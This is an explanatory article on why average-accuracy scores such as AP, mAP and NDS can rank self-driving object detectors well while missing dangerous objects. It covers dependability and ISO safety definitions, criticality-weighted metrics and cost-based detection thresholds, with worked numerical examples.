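# Safety versus average accuracy in the perception systems of self-driving vehicles

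## What do accuracy, reliability and safety mean for a perception system?

The perception system of a self-driving vehicle is the set of sensors and software that works out which cars, cyclists and pedestrians are around the vehicle, where they are and how they are moving. Its central part is the object detector, software that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. Researchers mostly compare detectors by average accuracy, meaning how closely that list matches the objects really present over a large set of recorded scenes, with every object counting the same. Safety is narrower and concerns whether the vehicle's mistakes hurt anyone. The two overlap a good deal, since a detector that finds nothing is neither accurate nor safe, but they differ when a few objects matter far more than the rest. Engineers also speak of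 reliability, which for a vehicle means driving without needless interruption.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, the vehicle carrying the sensors and detector. Its cameras record her, and some of its lidar pulses bounce back off her coat. The detector uses this data to compute boxes, each a guess that an object of some class fills a certain volume of space. Every box has a confidence score, and many detectors also estimate how fast the object is moving. The detector reports only the boxes whose scores are above a fixed setting called the detection threshold.

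The list goes to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. If the pedestrian is on the list, the planner computes a path that slows the vehicle, and the vehicle brakes. If her box scored 0.28 and the threshold is 0.30, the list shows the road ahead as empty. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) treats this division into separate modules as the typical design for autonomous driving.

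To score a detector, researchers run it on recorded drives and compare its output with the objects people have already marked, known as the ground truth. A reported box counts as correct when its centre is close enough to the centre of a real object. A real object with no matching box is a miss (a false negative), and a box with no matching object is a false alarm (a false positive). Researchers choose the distance limit. nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, uses limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A box 3 metres from a pedestrian is therefore correct under the 4-metre limit, but under the 2-metre limit the box counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as a miss.

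Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Suppose a street scene holds 20 objects and the detector reports 18, of which 16 are real. It has missed 4 objects and raised 2 false alarms, so recall is 16/20, or 0.80, and precision is 16/18, or about 0.89. If lowering the threshold, with nothing else changed, makes the detector report 30 objects, of which 19 are real, recall rises to 0.95 and precision falls to 0.63.

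Neither ratio depends on which objects the detector missed. The object still missed at the lower threshold could be the pedestrian or a parked van 45 metres behind the ego vehicle. Average precision (AP), which researchers usually use to rank detectors, combines precision at all levels of recall into one number and also gives every object the same weight. Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all decisions that were right, cannot be calculated because, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi point out, an image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should leave unreported.

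### Reliability and safety in dependability engineering

"Reliability" and "safety" had settled meanings in computing long before anyone scored object detectors. Both terms belong to dependability engineering, the study of when a computer system deserves the trust people place in it. A joint committee of computer engineers began work on a common vocabulary in 1980, and in 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published the version that Ceccarelli and Montecchi use, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. It defines reliability as "continuity of correct service" and safety as "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". A service is a system's behaviour as its user perceives it, and the user can be another system. In a self-driving vehicle, the planner is the user of the detector, and the passenger is the user of the vehicle.

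Avižienis and colleagues also define "catastrophic", by comparing the harm that a failure does with the benefit that correct service would have brought. The two are of similar size in a minor failure, but in a catastrophic failure the harm is greater by orders of magnitude, "or even incommensurably" so. The benefit of a self-driving vehicle is a completed trip. A needless stop at an empty crossing delays the trip by half a minute, so it is a minor failure (provided nobody is following too closely). Running over a pedestrian is a catastrophic failure.

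These properties can conflict. A vehicle that is never driven harms nobody but provides no service. Avižienis and colleagues write that safety and availability, the readiness to provide service, conflict and force designers to make trade-offs. Ceccarelli and Montecchi make the same point about safety and reliability.

### Why most detector errors harm nobody

Avižienis and colleagues also describe how a defect can lead to harm. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service goes wrong. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

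Suppose the recordings used to train the detector contained hardly anyone carrying a large flat object. This gap is a fault, and it stays dormant until the pedestrian steps out with a sheet of plywood. The detector then computes wrong internal values and a score of 0.28, which is the error. The detector fails when it leaves her off the list it reports. For the planner, that failure is an external fault, and it produces a new error, a path through the space where she is standing. The vehicle as a whole fails only when it drives along that path. What counts as the fault depends on who is analysing the system. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell remark in an earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, that the concept of a fault serves to stop an endless search for earlier causes. One engineer may name the training data as the fault, and another the decision to collect it on suburban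 roads.

A missed detection is therefore a failure of the detector but only an error within the vehicle. In the 2004 account, whether that error becomes a failure of the vehicle depends on two things.

Whether a perception error causes harm depends partly on the structure of the system, especially its redundancy. A second detector that uses only lidar may detect a pedestrian that the camera-based detector missed. Redundancy can also be accidental, as when the planner is already slowing the vehicle for a red light.

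The other is how the vehicle uses the faulty information. Later data may overwrite it. Half a second later, the pedestrian has turned, the plywood no longer hides her, and her score clears the threshold. At 50 km/h the vehicle has travelled about 7 metres by then, which may be too far. Or the planner may never need the information. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give the example of two other vehicles, one heading straight for the ego vehicle and one driving away from it at a higher speed. Missing the departing vehicle is an error, but it does not affect whether a path is sensible.

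Redundancy protects against independent faults, but Avižienis and colleagues warn that related faults tend to produce similar errors, which make all the channels fail together. For example, two detectors trained on the same recordings may both miss the woman with the plywood. The number of misses is therefore a poor guide to the number of crashes, because hundreds of misses may have no effect while one that gets past every safeguard can kill someone.

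### From the definition of safety to a rule for detectors

Ceccarelli and Montecchi apply the 2004 definitions to object detectors. A planner can respond only to the objects the detector reports, so if the detector misses an object on a collision course, even a good planner will plan the wrong path. They classify such a miss under safety because it can end in catastrophe, and a false alarm under reliability because it can make the vehicle brake needlessly, which interrupts the service. Since safety concerns only catastrophes, they conclude that a detector must find as many of the dangerous objects as possible, "even at the cost of raising some false alarms".

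The rule applies only to dangerous objects, so it is much weaker than requiring high recall for all objects. To identify the dangerous ones, Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a criticality, a number for how much it matters to the ego vehicle at that moment. They acknowledge that high recall with low precision would satisfy safety alone, so they keep reliability in their scoring to limit false alarms. In their view, keeping the vehicle moving may even require accepting some risk of collision as unavoidable.

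The weak point is the sorting of errors into two bins. It works if a needless stop is a nuisance and nothing worse.

### The definition in road-vehicle standards

Carmakers use another definition. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It sorts safety requirements into four levels, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent).

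A detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning in this sense. The hardware and code may all work as intended, but the trained network may be too weak for the scene. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers risk from such "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification and limits of technical performance, such as a sensor with too short a range. ISO now lists the standard as due for revision.

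In ISO (2022), risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk is unreasonable when it is unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Developers turn this into an acceptance criterion. One example in the standard is a rate of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, though the standard does not specify X.

This seems a much looser demand than the absence of catastrophe. Taken as an ideal, the 2004 definition makes a detector unsafe if it could ever miss a dangerous object, and it would justify any number of false alarms to prevent one more miss. Designers would have to keep lowering the detection threshold until the vehicle stopped for everything. Ceccarelli and Montecchi report that when a detector's recall, weighted by how critical each object is, reaches 1, its precision, weighted in the same way, is typically 0.

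But Avižienis and colleagues reject that reading. They want their attributes understood in a "relative, probabilistic, sense", because faults are unavoidable and no system is ever totally safe, and they expect a system's specification to state how frequent and how severe its failures may be. Their definition therefore also comes down to a tolerable rate, which somebody has to choose and defend. This changes the rule for detectors, because a developer may stop accepting more false alarms to increase recall once the vehicle meets that rate. The claim that a vehicle is safe becomes a statistical claim about rare events, which is hard to check.

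Before that point, it is less clear how many false alarms a system should accept to avoid one miss, and the definition of a catastrophic failure does not settle the question. If the harm exceeds the lost benefit by orders of magnitude, avoiding a miss justifies a definite number of false alarms, perhaps a very large one. If the harm and the benefit cannot be measured on a common scale, no such number exists.

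The two definitions still differ when both describe a rate. Risk includes harm of any severity, so whiplash from needless hard braking counts against safety under ISO's definition, although few people would call it a catastrophe. In a similar example in ISO 21448, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes the car. The standard treats this false alarm as a safety problem and analyses it with the same concepts it applies to a miss. By the industry's own standard, then, Ceccarelli and Montecchi simplify when they place misses under safety and false alarms under reliability.

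### Why the vehicle, its speed and the traffic matter

In ISO 21448, a hazard is caused by the behaviour of the whole vehicle. A wrong output from one element, such as a detector, is an "output insufficiency", which leads to hazardous behaviour either alone or together with the shortcomings of other elements. Which of these applies depends on the rest of the system, including any human driver. Under partial automation (Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5), the driver must still watch the road and can brake for a pedestrian the detector missed. At Level 4, the system must provide its own fallback. A detector moved from a Level 2 car to a Level 4 car therefore has the same recall but no longer has a driver to compensate for its misses.

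Speed matters as much. If the brakes slow a car by 7 metres per second every second, and we ignore the system's reaction time, the car stops from 30 km/h in about 5 metres, from 50 km/h in about 14, and from 100 km/h in about 55. The nuScenes detection task covers only objects within 50 metres of the ego vehicle. A detector with perfect recall on that task might serve a slow shuttle bus well. But even if it reported a stationary obstacle as soon as the obstacle came within 50 metres, a car travelling at 100 km/h would hit the obstacle unless the car could steer around it. ISO accordingly counts vehicle speed and sensing capability among the conditions that make up a system's operational design domain, the circumstances in which the system should function.

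Which misses are dangerous depends on the traffic. Ceccarelli and Montecchi suggest that a detector with few serious false alarms could be safe on a highway in light traffic, but that the same detector would be unfit for a city, where cars approach from almost any angle, if it missed too many dangerous objects. Their example is based on the direction and density of traffic. Highway speed adds danger because it lengthens the distance at which a miss becomes fatal, so a highway is not necessarily an easy case. They advise starting from the requirements of the intended use and then choosing the detector. They tested nine detectors and state that their analysis does not prove any of them safe.

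## Why can a detector with a high average score still be unsafe?

A detector with a high average score can still be unsafe because the score depends on how many objects it finds, regardless of how much harm missing a particular object could cause. A detector that finds more objects usually finds more of the dangerous ones too, but a higher score doesn't guarantee this.

### Computing average precision

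To compute average precision for one class of object, researchers sort the detector's boxes by confidence, highest first, and go down the list. At each box they work out precision and recall for the list so far, as if the detection threshold lay just below that box. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give the formula as

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the n-th threshold. Each gain in recall counts in proportion to the precision at that point.

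Suppose a scene holds four real objects and the detector reports four boxes. In order of confidence they are right, right, wrong and right.

| Box | Correct? | Recall so far | Precision so far | Added to AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 |
| 3 | no | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

AP is the sum of the last column, 0.6875, and it would be the same whichever of the four objects the detector had missed.

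AP also covers all thresholds, while a vehicle on the road uses only one. If the threshold is between the second and third boxes, this detector reports half the objects and no false alarms. If it is below the fourth box, the detector reports three of the four objects and one false alarm. Both settings have the same AP. F1, another common score, is calculated at a single threshold as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), but like AP, it gives every object the same weight.

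Benchmarks then average the AP scores themselves. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) leaves out the points where recall or precision is below 10%, because the values there are noisy, and rescales the rest. It averages AP over the four distance limits and ten object classes to get mean average precision (mAP). Averaging over classes stops a detector from scoring well on cars alone, which matters in a dataset with about 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians per labelled frame. It also gives traffic cones the same weight as pedestrians.

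Detectors with nearly the same mAP can differ widely on individual classes. PointPillars, which uses lidar, had an mAP of 30.5%, and MonoDIS, which uses cameras, had 30.4%. PointPillars did better on pedestrians, with an AP of 59.7% compared with 37.0% for MonoDIS, but its AP for bicycles was only 1.1%, compared with 24.5%. Both detectors are long out of date, but benchmarks still average over classes in this way.

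The main nuScenes score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), adds five measures of how well the detector describes the objects it finds. These are the average errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for example). The formula is

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

so mAP supplies half of the score and the five errors supply the other half. PointPillars had an NDS of 45.3% and MonoDIS only 38.4%, mainly because MonoDIS misjudged positions and velocities by more. A planner does need good velocities. But researchers measure these errors only on objects that the detector found, so one more miss normally affects only the half of NDS that comes from mAP.

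### Two detectors and five dangerous objects

In this example with invented numbers, 100 objects surround the ego vehicle, and 5 of them are on a collision path with it. Detector A misses 10 distant parked cars. Detector B misses 5 distant cars and 3 of the objects on the collision path. Neither raises a false alarm, so precision is 1 throughout and AP equals recall.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
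|---|---|---|
| Objects missed | 10 | 8 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AP | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Found on the collision path | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Detector B ranks higher on all three scores, and it would leave three objects on a collision path off the planner's list.

For this to happen, detector B has to miss 60% of the dangerous objects and only about 5% of the others. That would be odd, since dangerous objects tend to be near and near objects tend to be easy to detect. Ceccarelli and Montecchi found that objects more than 25 metres away accounted for a significant part of the misses in their tests. The pattern becomes plausible when the same circumstance makes an object both dangerous and hard to detect, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van or a cyclist rides without lights at night.

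### What an average leaves out

The simplest omission from the nuScenes score is distance, since a miss at 48 metres counts as much as a miss at 5 metres. The dataset's makers do break results down by distance and by class, but *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that they keep these breakdowns out of the main score to reduce complexity.

The rule for matching predicted boxes to real objects can also make a score a poor measure of safety. KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012, counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the real object's box by a set amount. A pedestrian takes up so little ground that a predicted box less than a metre to one side may not overlap the real one at all. KITTI counts this as both a miss and a false alarm, although a planner would probably brake for the misplaced box. Partly for this reason, Caesar and colleagues chose to match boxes in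 nuScenes by the distance between their centres.

Recall also doesn't measure how long a miss lasts. nuScenes has two labelled frames per second, so an object can appear in at most 40 labelled frames in a 20-second scene. If a detector misses a cyclist in 8 of those 40 frames, its recall for her is 0.80, whether the misses are single frames scattered through the scene or four seconds in a row. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame can often bridge a gap of one frame, but in a four-second gap at 50 km/h, the ego vehicle travels about 56 metres without detecting her.

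Caesar and colleagues devised a measure called the longest gap duration, which is the longest time for which a tracker loses an object. When they built trackers on three detectors, the one based on MonoDIS had the shortest gaps. But on the main tracking score, which determines leaderboard rank, it reached only 4.5%, against 17.9% for the tracker built on Megvii, the best lidar detector of the time. Fong and colleagues add that no tracking measure explicitly covers the highest recall a tracker can reach, which they consider essential wherever very few misses are tolerable.

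A detector's misses may also cluster in particular conditions. In nuScenes, about 11.6% of the labelled frames come from night drives. If every frame holds roughly the same number of objects, a detector that finds 95% of them by day and 52% at night has an overall recall of 90%, yet a passenger who travels only at night depends on a detector that misses nearly half the objects. The safeguards meant to compensate for missed objects also have to handle many misses at once.

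The score leaves out some objects. The nuScenes annotators discarded boxes that contained no lidar or radar points, since such objects were probably hidden or far away. A child completely hidden behind a van therefore does not count as a miss, even though the vehicle could hit her a second later. The exclusion is fair to the detector, which cannot find what the sensors did not reach. Rare kinds of object can also be left out. The most common class in the dataset has about 10,000 annotations for every one of the rarest, and the detection task covers only 10 of the 23 classes, leaving out animals.

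### A safety score set against F1

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score meant to expose such cases. The environmental perception safety metric (EPSM) combines a score for object detection with one for lane detection. The object score, S_obj, runs from 0 (a high risk of death) to 1 (safe), and the team computes it in three steps.

They begin with each object's criticality, C. For vehicles it depends mostly on the time to collision (TTC), the time until the two paths meet:

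C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

C is about 0.99 when the time is one second, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and 0.01 at four. The team computes similar values for near misses and for vehicles approaching from behind, and uses the largest of the three. A pedestrian has a criticality of 1 within the distance she covers in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres at a normal walk.

Severity, I, estimates how bad the collision would be, using statistical models fitted to real crashes. For pedestrians, the model uses the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age. For a 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h, it gives probabilities of about 5% for death and 80% for serious injury, which the team's scale converts to a severity of about 0.64. For collisions between vehicles, the model uses relative speed and the direction of impact.

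The last step multiplies the two, w = C × I, and combines the results for all objects in the scene:

S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here c is each object's criticality. The worst miss counts 16 times and the next worst 4 times, so many good detections cannot make up for one dangerous miss. The paper says that it sorts the weights in increasing order, but its stated aim requires the worst to come first. A detected object must add nothing to the top line, or perfect detection could not score 1.

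Suppose there are ten objects. One is a car about to hit the ego vehicle, with C = 1 and I = 0.9, and the other nine each have a criticality of 0.1. If the detector misses only that car and raises no false alarms, F1 is 0.95 and S_obj is 0.16. Without the factors of 16 and 4, S_obj would be 0.53.

The study's main example is a scene at an intersection. A car approaches from the left on a collision course, and the simulated detector misses it throughout. S_obj falls from 0.74 in frame 1, rated "good" on the team's scale, to 0.04 in frame 28, in the class with a high risk of death. F1 meanwhile stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Missing the car lowers F1 by the same amount however close the car is.

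Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because the formula for S_obj includes the time to collision and so S_obj must fall as a missed car gets closer. The example still matters because the car hits the ego vehicle in the recorded scenario, so the detector had a high F1 score despite making a fatal kind of mistake.

Gamerdinger and colleagues also computed the scores for 159 simulated scenarios, 4,995 frames in all, from the DeepAccident dataset. Mean recall was 0.95 and mean F1 was 0.97, and F1 never fell below 0.80. S_obj averaged 0.70 but ranged from 0.02 to 1.00. These figures do not measure how often real detectors make such mistakes, because every scenario ends in a crash and the team used a statistical model of a lidar detector instead of a trained network to produce dangerous misses on purpose. They report that the ordinary scores and the safety scores agree in most scenarios.

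The score has no term for false alarms, so a detector that reported an obstacle everywhere would get a perfect S_obj. The radius of the pedestrian circle is also well below the stopping distance from 50 km/h, so a car at that speed may be unable to stop for a pedestrian who is still outside the circle. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, instead treats any pedestrian on the road ahead within twice the braking distance as critical.

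### What the main benchmarks rank by in 2026

The main detection leaderboards still rank detectors by average scores. nuScenes uses the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Since 2020 it has also reported how much a detector's errors change a planner's output, but that measure does not set the ranking. New research also uses averages. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), for example, uses mean average precision (mAP) and NDS on 6,019 labelled frames with about 122,000 objects. With that many objects, missing one more object lowers overall recall by less than 0.00001.

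Waymo, the robotaxi company, also publishes a large driving dataset with leaderboards, which remain active according to its *Challenges* page. The *3D Detection* leaderboard ranks detectors by mAPH, a version of mAP that gives less credit for a detected object if the detector gets its heading wrong. The score is an average over vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, so pedestrians make up a third of it. The *2D Detection* leaderboard, for camera images, uses plain mAP. Neither score depends on whether an object is in the vehicle's way.

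Waymo's *E2E Driving* leaderboard evaluates end-to-end systems, which go from sensor data to a driving path without a separate list of objects. It compares each proposed path with paths that human raters have scored from 0 to 10, and averages the results over 11 types of scenario. The final score is still an average, but it is based on the driving path, so misperceiving a parked car lowers the score only if the error changes the path. The leaderboard cannot rank standalone object detectors.

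People outside the field sometimes read these scores as measures of safety. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* states that NDS "directly supports 'Safety'" because it measures how well a system detects objects. This is true only to the extent that detecting more objects means detecting more of the dangerous ones.

### How far average scores can be trusted

One good reason to keep using averages is that they make detectors easier to compare. KITTI publishes separate rankings for each class and level of difficulty, and Fong and colleagues report that most papers ended up comparing only results for cars at medium difficulty. Authors could also pick whichever ranking favoured their method. A single overall score makes that kind of selection harder, but a set of safety scores with adjustable settings could allow it again.

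Average scores are also quick to compute. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) needed about four minutes to compute such scores, but three days to test one detector in simulated driving. They also found that detectors with higher average precision (AP) had fewer collisions in the simulator, with a correlation of about 0.90 across 16 detectors. This is evidence that average scores are relevant to safety.

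The correlation supports only a limited use of the scores, however. Schreier and colleagues recommend them for "rougher comparisons among models", and they tested only one planner. A correlation also concerns only the order of the detectors, so it doesn't show whether the best one is safe enough. All 16 could crash too often. The gaps near the top of a ranking are also small. In Ceccarelli and Montecchi's tests, the two best detectors had APs of 0.889 and 0.886 under the 4-metre limit, close enough that their order reversed when objects were weighted by criticality. A developer can reasonably use AP to discard a weak detector, but choosing between those two requires checking which cars each one missed.

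## How many false alarms is one missed object worth?

If missing an object does 1,000 times as much harm as raising a false alarm, a vehicle should respond to anything with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. This calculation uses only the probability that the object is real and the ratio of the two harms. A developer who has used average precision to discard weak detectors still needs it to set the detection threshold.

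### The expected-cost threshold

Suppose the detector has a candidate, a box that may or may not contain a real object, and p is the probability that it does. Responding to a candidate that isn't real costs C_fa, so responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa. Ignoring a real one costs C_miss, so ignoring has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Responding is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × C_fa ≤ p × C_miss

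which rearranges to

p ≥ C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or just under 0.001. Only the ratio matters, so if one miss is as bad as λ false alarms, the threshold is 1/(1 + λ).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general. He points out that a classifier trained for accuracy implicitly uses a threshold of 0.5, and that acting on the less probable outcome can be right when one error is worse than the other.

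His full formula also includes the costs of correct decisions, which matter when the car brakes late. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and braking late would only reduce the harm to the equivalent of 600. Braking then prevents harm equal to 400 false alarms, and the threshold rises from 0.001 to 1/401, or about 0.0025. C_miss is therefore the harm that a response would have prevented, which may be less than the full harm of the collision.

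Psychologists had used the same reasoning for decades in signal detection theory, the study of how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present. In the version in Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), the observer compares how well the evidence fits each possibility. If correct decisions cost nothing, the observer should respond when

P(evidence | object) / P(evidence | no object) ≥ [P(no object) / P(object)] × [C_fa / C_miss]

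This is equivalent to the rule above by Bayes' theorem, but it explicitly includes the base rate, the fraction of candidates that are real objects. If 1 candidate in 10,000 is real and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the right-hand side is about 10, so the sensor data must be about ten times as likely with an object there as without one. A vehicle can therefore treat misses as far worse than false alarms without having to brake for every shadow.

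Any detection threshold implies how many false alarms a miss is worth, even if nobody chose that number. If scores were true probabilities, the threshold of 0.30 that left the pedestrian with the plywood off the list would make a miss worth only 2.3 false alarms. Yet evaluations commonly fix the threshold at values such as 0.3 or 0.5, according to work by Kuzucu and colleagues cited in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026).

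Choosing a detection threshold by F-score also implies how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calculated this number for a camera-based detector on BDD100K, a large set of driving images. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 amounts to accepting about 1.8 false alarms per avoided miss. For F2, which gives more weight to recall, the figure is about 6.2. Neither score is suitable for tuning a detector if one thinks a missed pedestrian is worth hundreds of needless slowdowns.

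### Why the last few catches cost so much

Real dangers are rare, so even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than correct detections. All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 candidates, 1 is a real danger, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other 9,999 that the detector reports as dangerous.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
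| Recall | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0019 |
| Dangers caught per 10,000 candidates | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| False alarms per 10,000 candidates | 1 | 20 | 19 |

Per 10,000 candidates, lowering the threshold catches an average of 0.04 more objects and adds about 19 false alarms, or about 475 false alarms per extra catch. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than 475 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the expected harm from both kinds of error, measured in false alarms, rises from 6 to 21 per 10,000 candidates. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the expected harm falls from 51 to 30.

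The higher threshold already provides 0.95 catches with a single false alarm. Lowering it adds only 0.04 catches and accounts for almost all of the roughly 20 false alarms at the lower threshold. A developer who looked only at the lower threshold's totals, about 20 false alarms per catch, could therefore underestimate how many false alarms each additional catch requires. However, the additional catches cut the number of missed dangers by four fifths, from 0.05 to 0.01.

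The result agrees with the threshold formula. Of the 19.04 extra reports, 0.04 are real, so the average probability that one is real is about 0.0021, or 1/476, which is the threshold 1/(1 + λ) for λ = 475. But this is an average over all the candidates between the two thresholds. Those just below the higher threshold are probably real more often than those just above the lower one, so for some values of λ a threshold in between would give the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms.

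### Different thresholds for different objects

So far a miss has had one fixed penalty. Elkan lets the penalties vary from case to case, and his example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $5,000 payment when it is above about 2%.

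The harm from missing an object on the road varies far more than that. It increases with impact speed and is greater for a pedestrian than for someone inside a car with airbags. Distance also matters because the vehicle may have time to detect a distant object in a later frame. At 50 km/h, with the braking performance assumed earlier, a car needs about 14 metres to stop. If a possible pedestrian is 60 metres ahead, the vehicle can collect about three more seconds of sensor data before it has to brake hard. Ignoring her in one frame therefore adds little risk at that distance, but may be fatal at 15 metres, where the car has to brake almost immediately.

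Some responses also do more harm than others. Easing off the accelerator delays the vehicle by a few seconds, whereas an emergency stop throws the passengers forward and may surprise the driver behind. Suppose easing off does 1 unit of harm and an emergency stop does 50, whether or not the object is real. If it is real, easing off prevents 40% of the harm from ignoring it, and stopping prevents all of it. If p is the probability that the object is real and M is the harm from ignoring a real object, the expected harm is pM for ignoring it, 1 + 0.6pM for easing off and 50 for stopping. Choosing the option with the least expected harm gives these thresholds, again with invented values of M.

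| Possible object | Harm if ignored (M) | Ease off if p is above | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead, vehicle at 50 km/h | 10,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0082 |
| Pedestrian ahead, vehicle at 20 km/h | 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.082 |
| Traffic cone ahead | 20 | 0.125 | never |
| Parked car 45 metres behind | 0 | never | never |

For a car travelling at 50 km/h, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pedestrian ahead justifies easing off but not an emergency stop. The same chance of a traffic cone justifies no response. A single detection threshold for all objects and all responses is therefore wrong for most of them. A threshold low enough to report the pedestrian also sends the planner many false detections of cones, and raising it enough to remove them filters out the pedestrian too.

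The planner can make these distinctions only if it receives the doubtful candidates along with their probabilities. A detector that deletes every box scored below 0.30 removes those candidates before the planner can consider them, usually without taking the vehicle's speed or path into account.

Taylor and colleagues propose a partial solution. Their rule estimates a separate probability for each box from 68 features, such as the box's size and how much it overlaps with stronger boxes, and keeps the box if the probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). But λ is the same for every object, so a missed parked car counts as much as a missed pedestrian.

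### Fixing the miss rate instead of the price

Someone who objects to putting a price on a death can instead set the highest acceptable miss rate and keep false alarms as low as that limit allows. This approach comes from statistical testing, where Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, fixed the probability of one kind of error and looked for the test that made the other kind least likely. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) describes this approach as one of three aims for a classifier, alongside minimising the total number of errors and minimising their total cost.

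Setting a limit on misses is appealing when harms are hard to measure. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of disease screening, where a wrong diagnosis can cause anxiety and pain that are hard to quantify precisely. A developer can still set such a limit even if a catastrophe is so bad that no λ exists, a possibility that Avižienis and colleagues leave open.

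The two approaches are closely related mathematically, and *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) solves problems with error limits by converting them into problems with costs. In the example of the 10,000 candidates, a 1% limit on missed dangers requires the lower threshold. Whoever sets that limit accepts, perhaps unknowingly, 475 false alarms for each additional danger detected.

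A limit on the true miss rate is also hard to enforce with limited data. The ideal classifier has a miss rate exactly at the limit, so a method that comes ever closer to it will sometimes exceed the limit. *Tightening Control* states the general result that no such method can guarantee staying within the limit with a finite sample, so a developer has to leave a margin below it.

Conformal risk control is a recent way to calculate that margin. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extended it to object detectors. In the version that Taylor and colleagues use, a developer takes n labelled images and works out, for each threshold, the average share of objects missed per image, R. The chosen threshold is the highest one for which

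(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The added 1 stands for a future image in which the detector misses everything. With 100 images and a limit of 20%, R can be at most 19.2%. With 100 images no limit below 1/101 is possible at all, even if the detector finds every object in them.

The guarantee applies to the average over new images, and only if those images come from the same conditions as the labelled ones. Taylor and colleagues tested it with a limit of 20% missed objects on DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and blowing sand. The detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects when it used a separate threshold for each kind of weather, but it missed 25.1% in fog when it used one threshold for all the images.

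The limit was much harder to keep to at night. On BDD100K, a detector with a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects after dark. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A developer who sets a limit on the miss rate has to accept however many false alarms result, and a car whose planner treated all 117 as real objects might never move.

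When the exchange rate λ between misses and false alarms is fixed, the outcome is the reverse. Taylor and colleagues found that separate thresholds for each kind of weather then brought no gain, with a weighted total of misses and false alarms between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold. But a fixed λ lets the miss rate rise in bad conditions, because the detector stops where catching another object would add too many false alarms. Someone who always travels at night would then run a higher risk than someone who travels by day.

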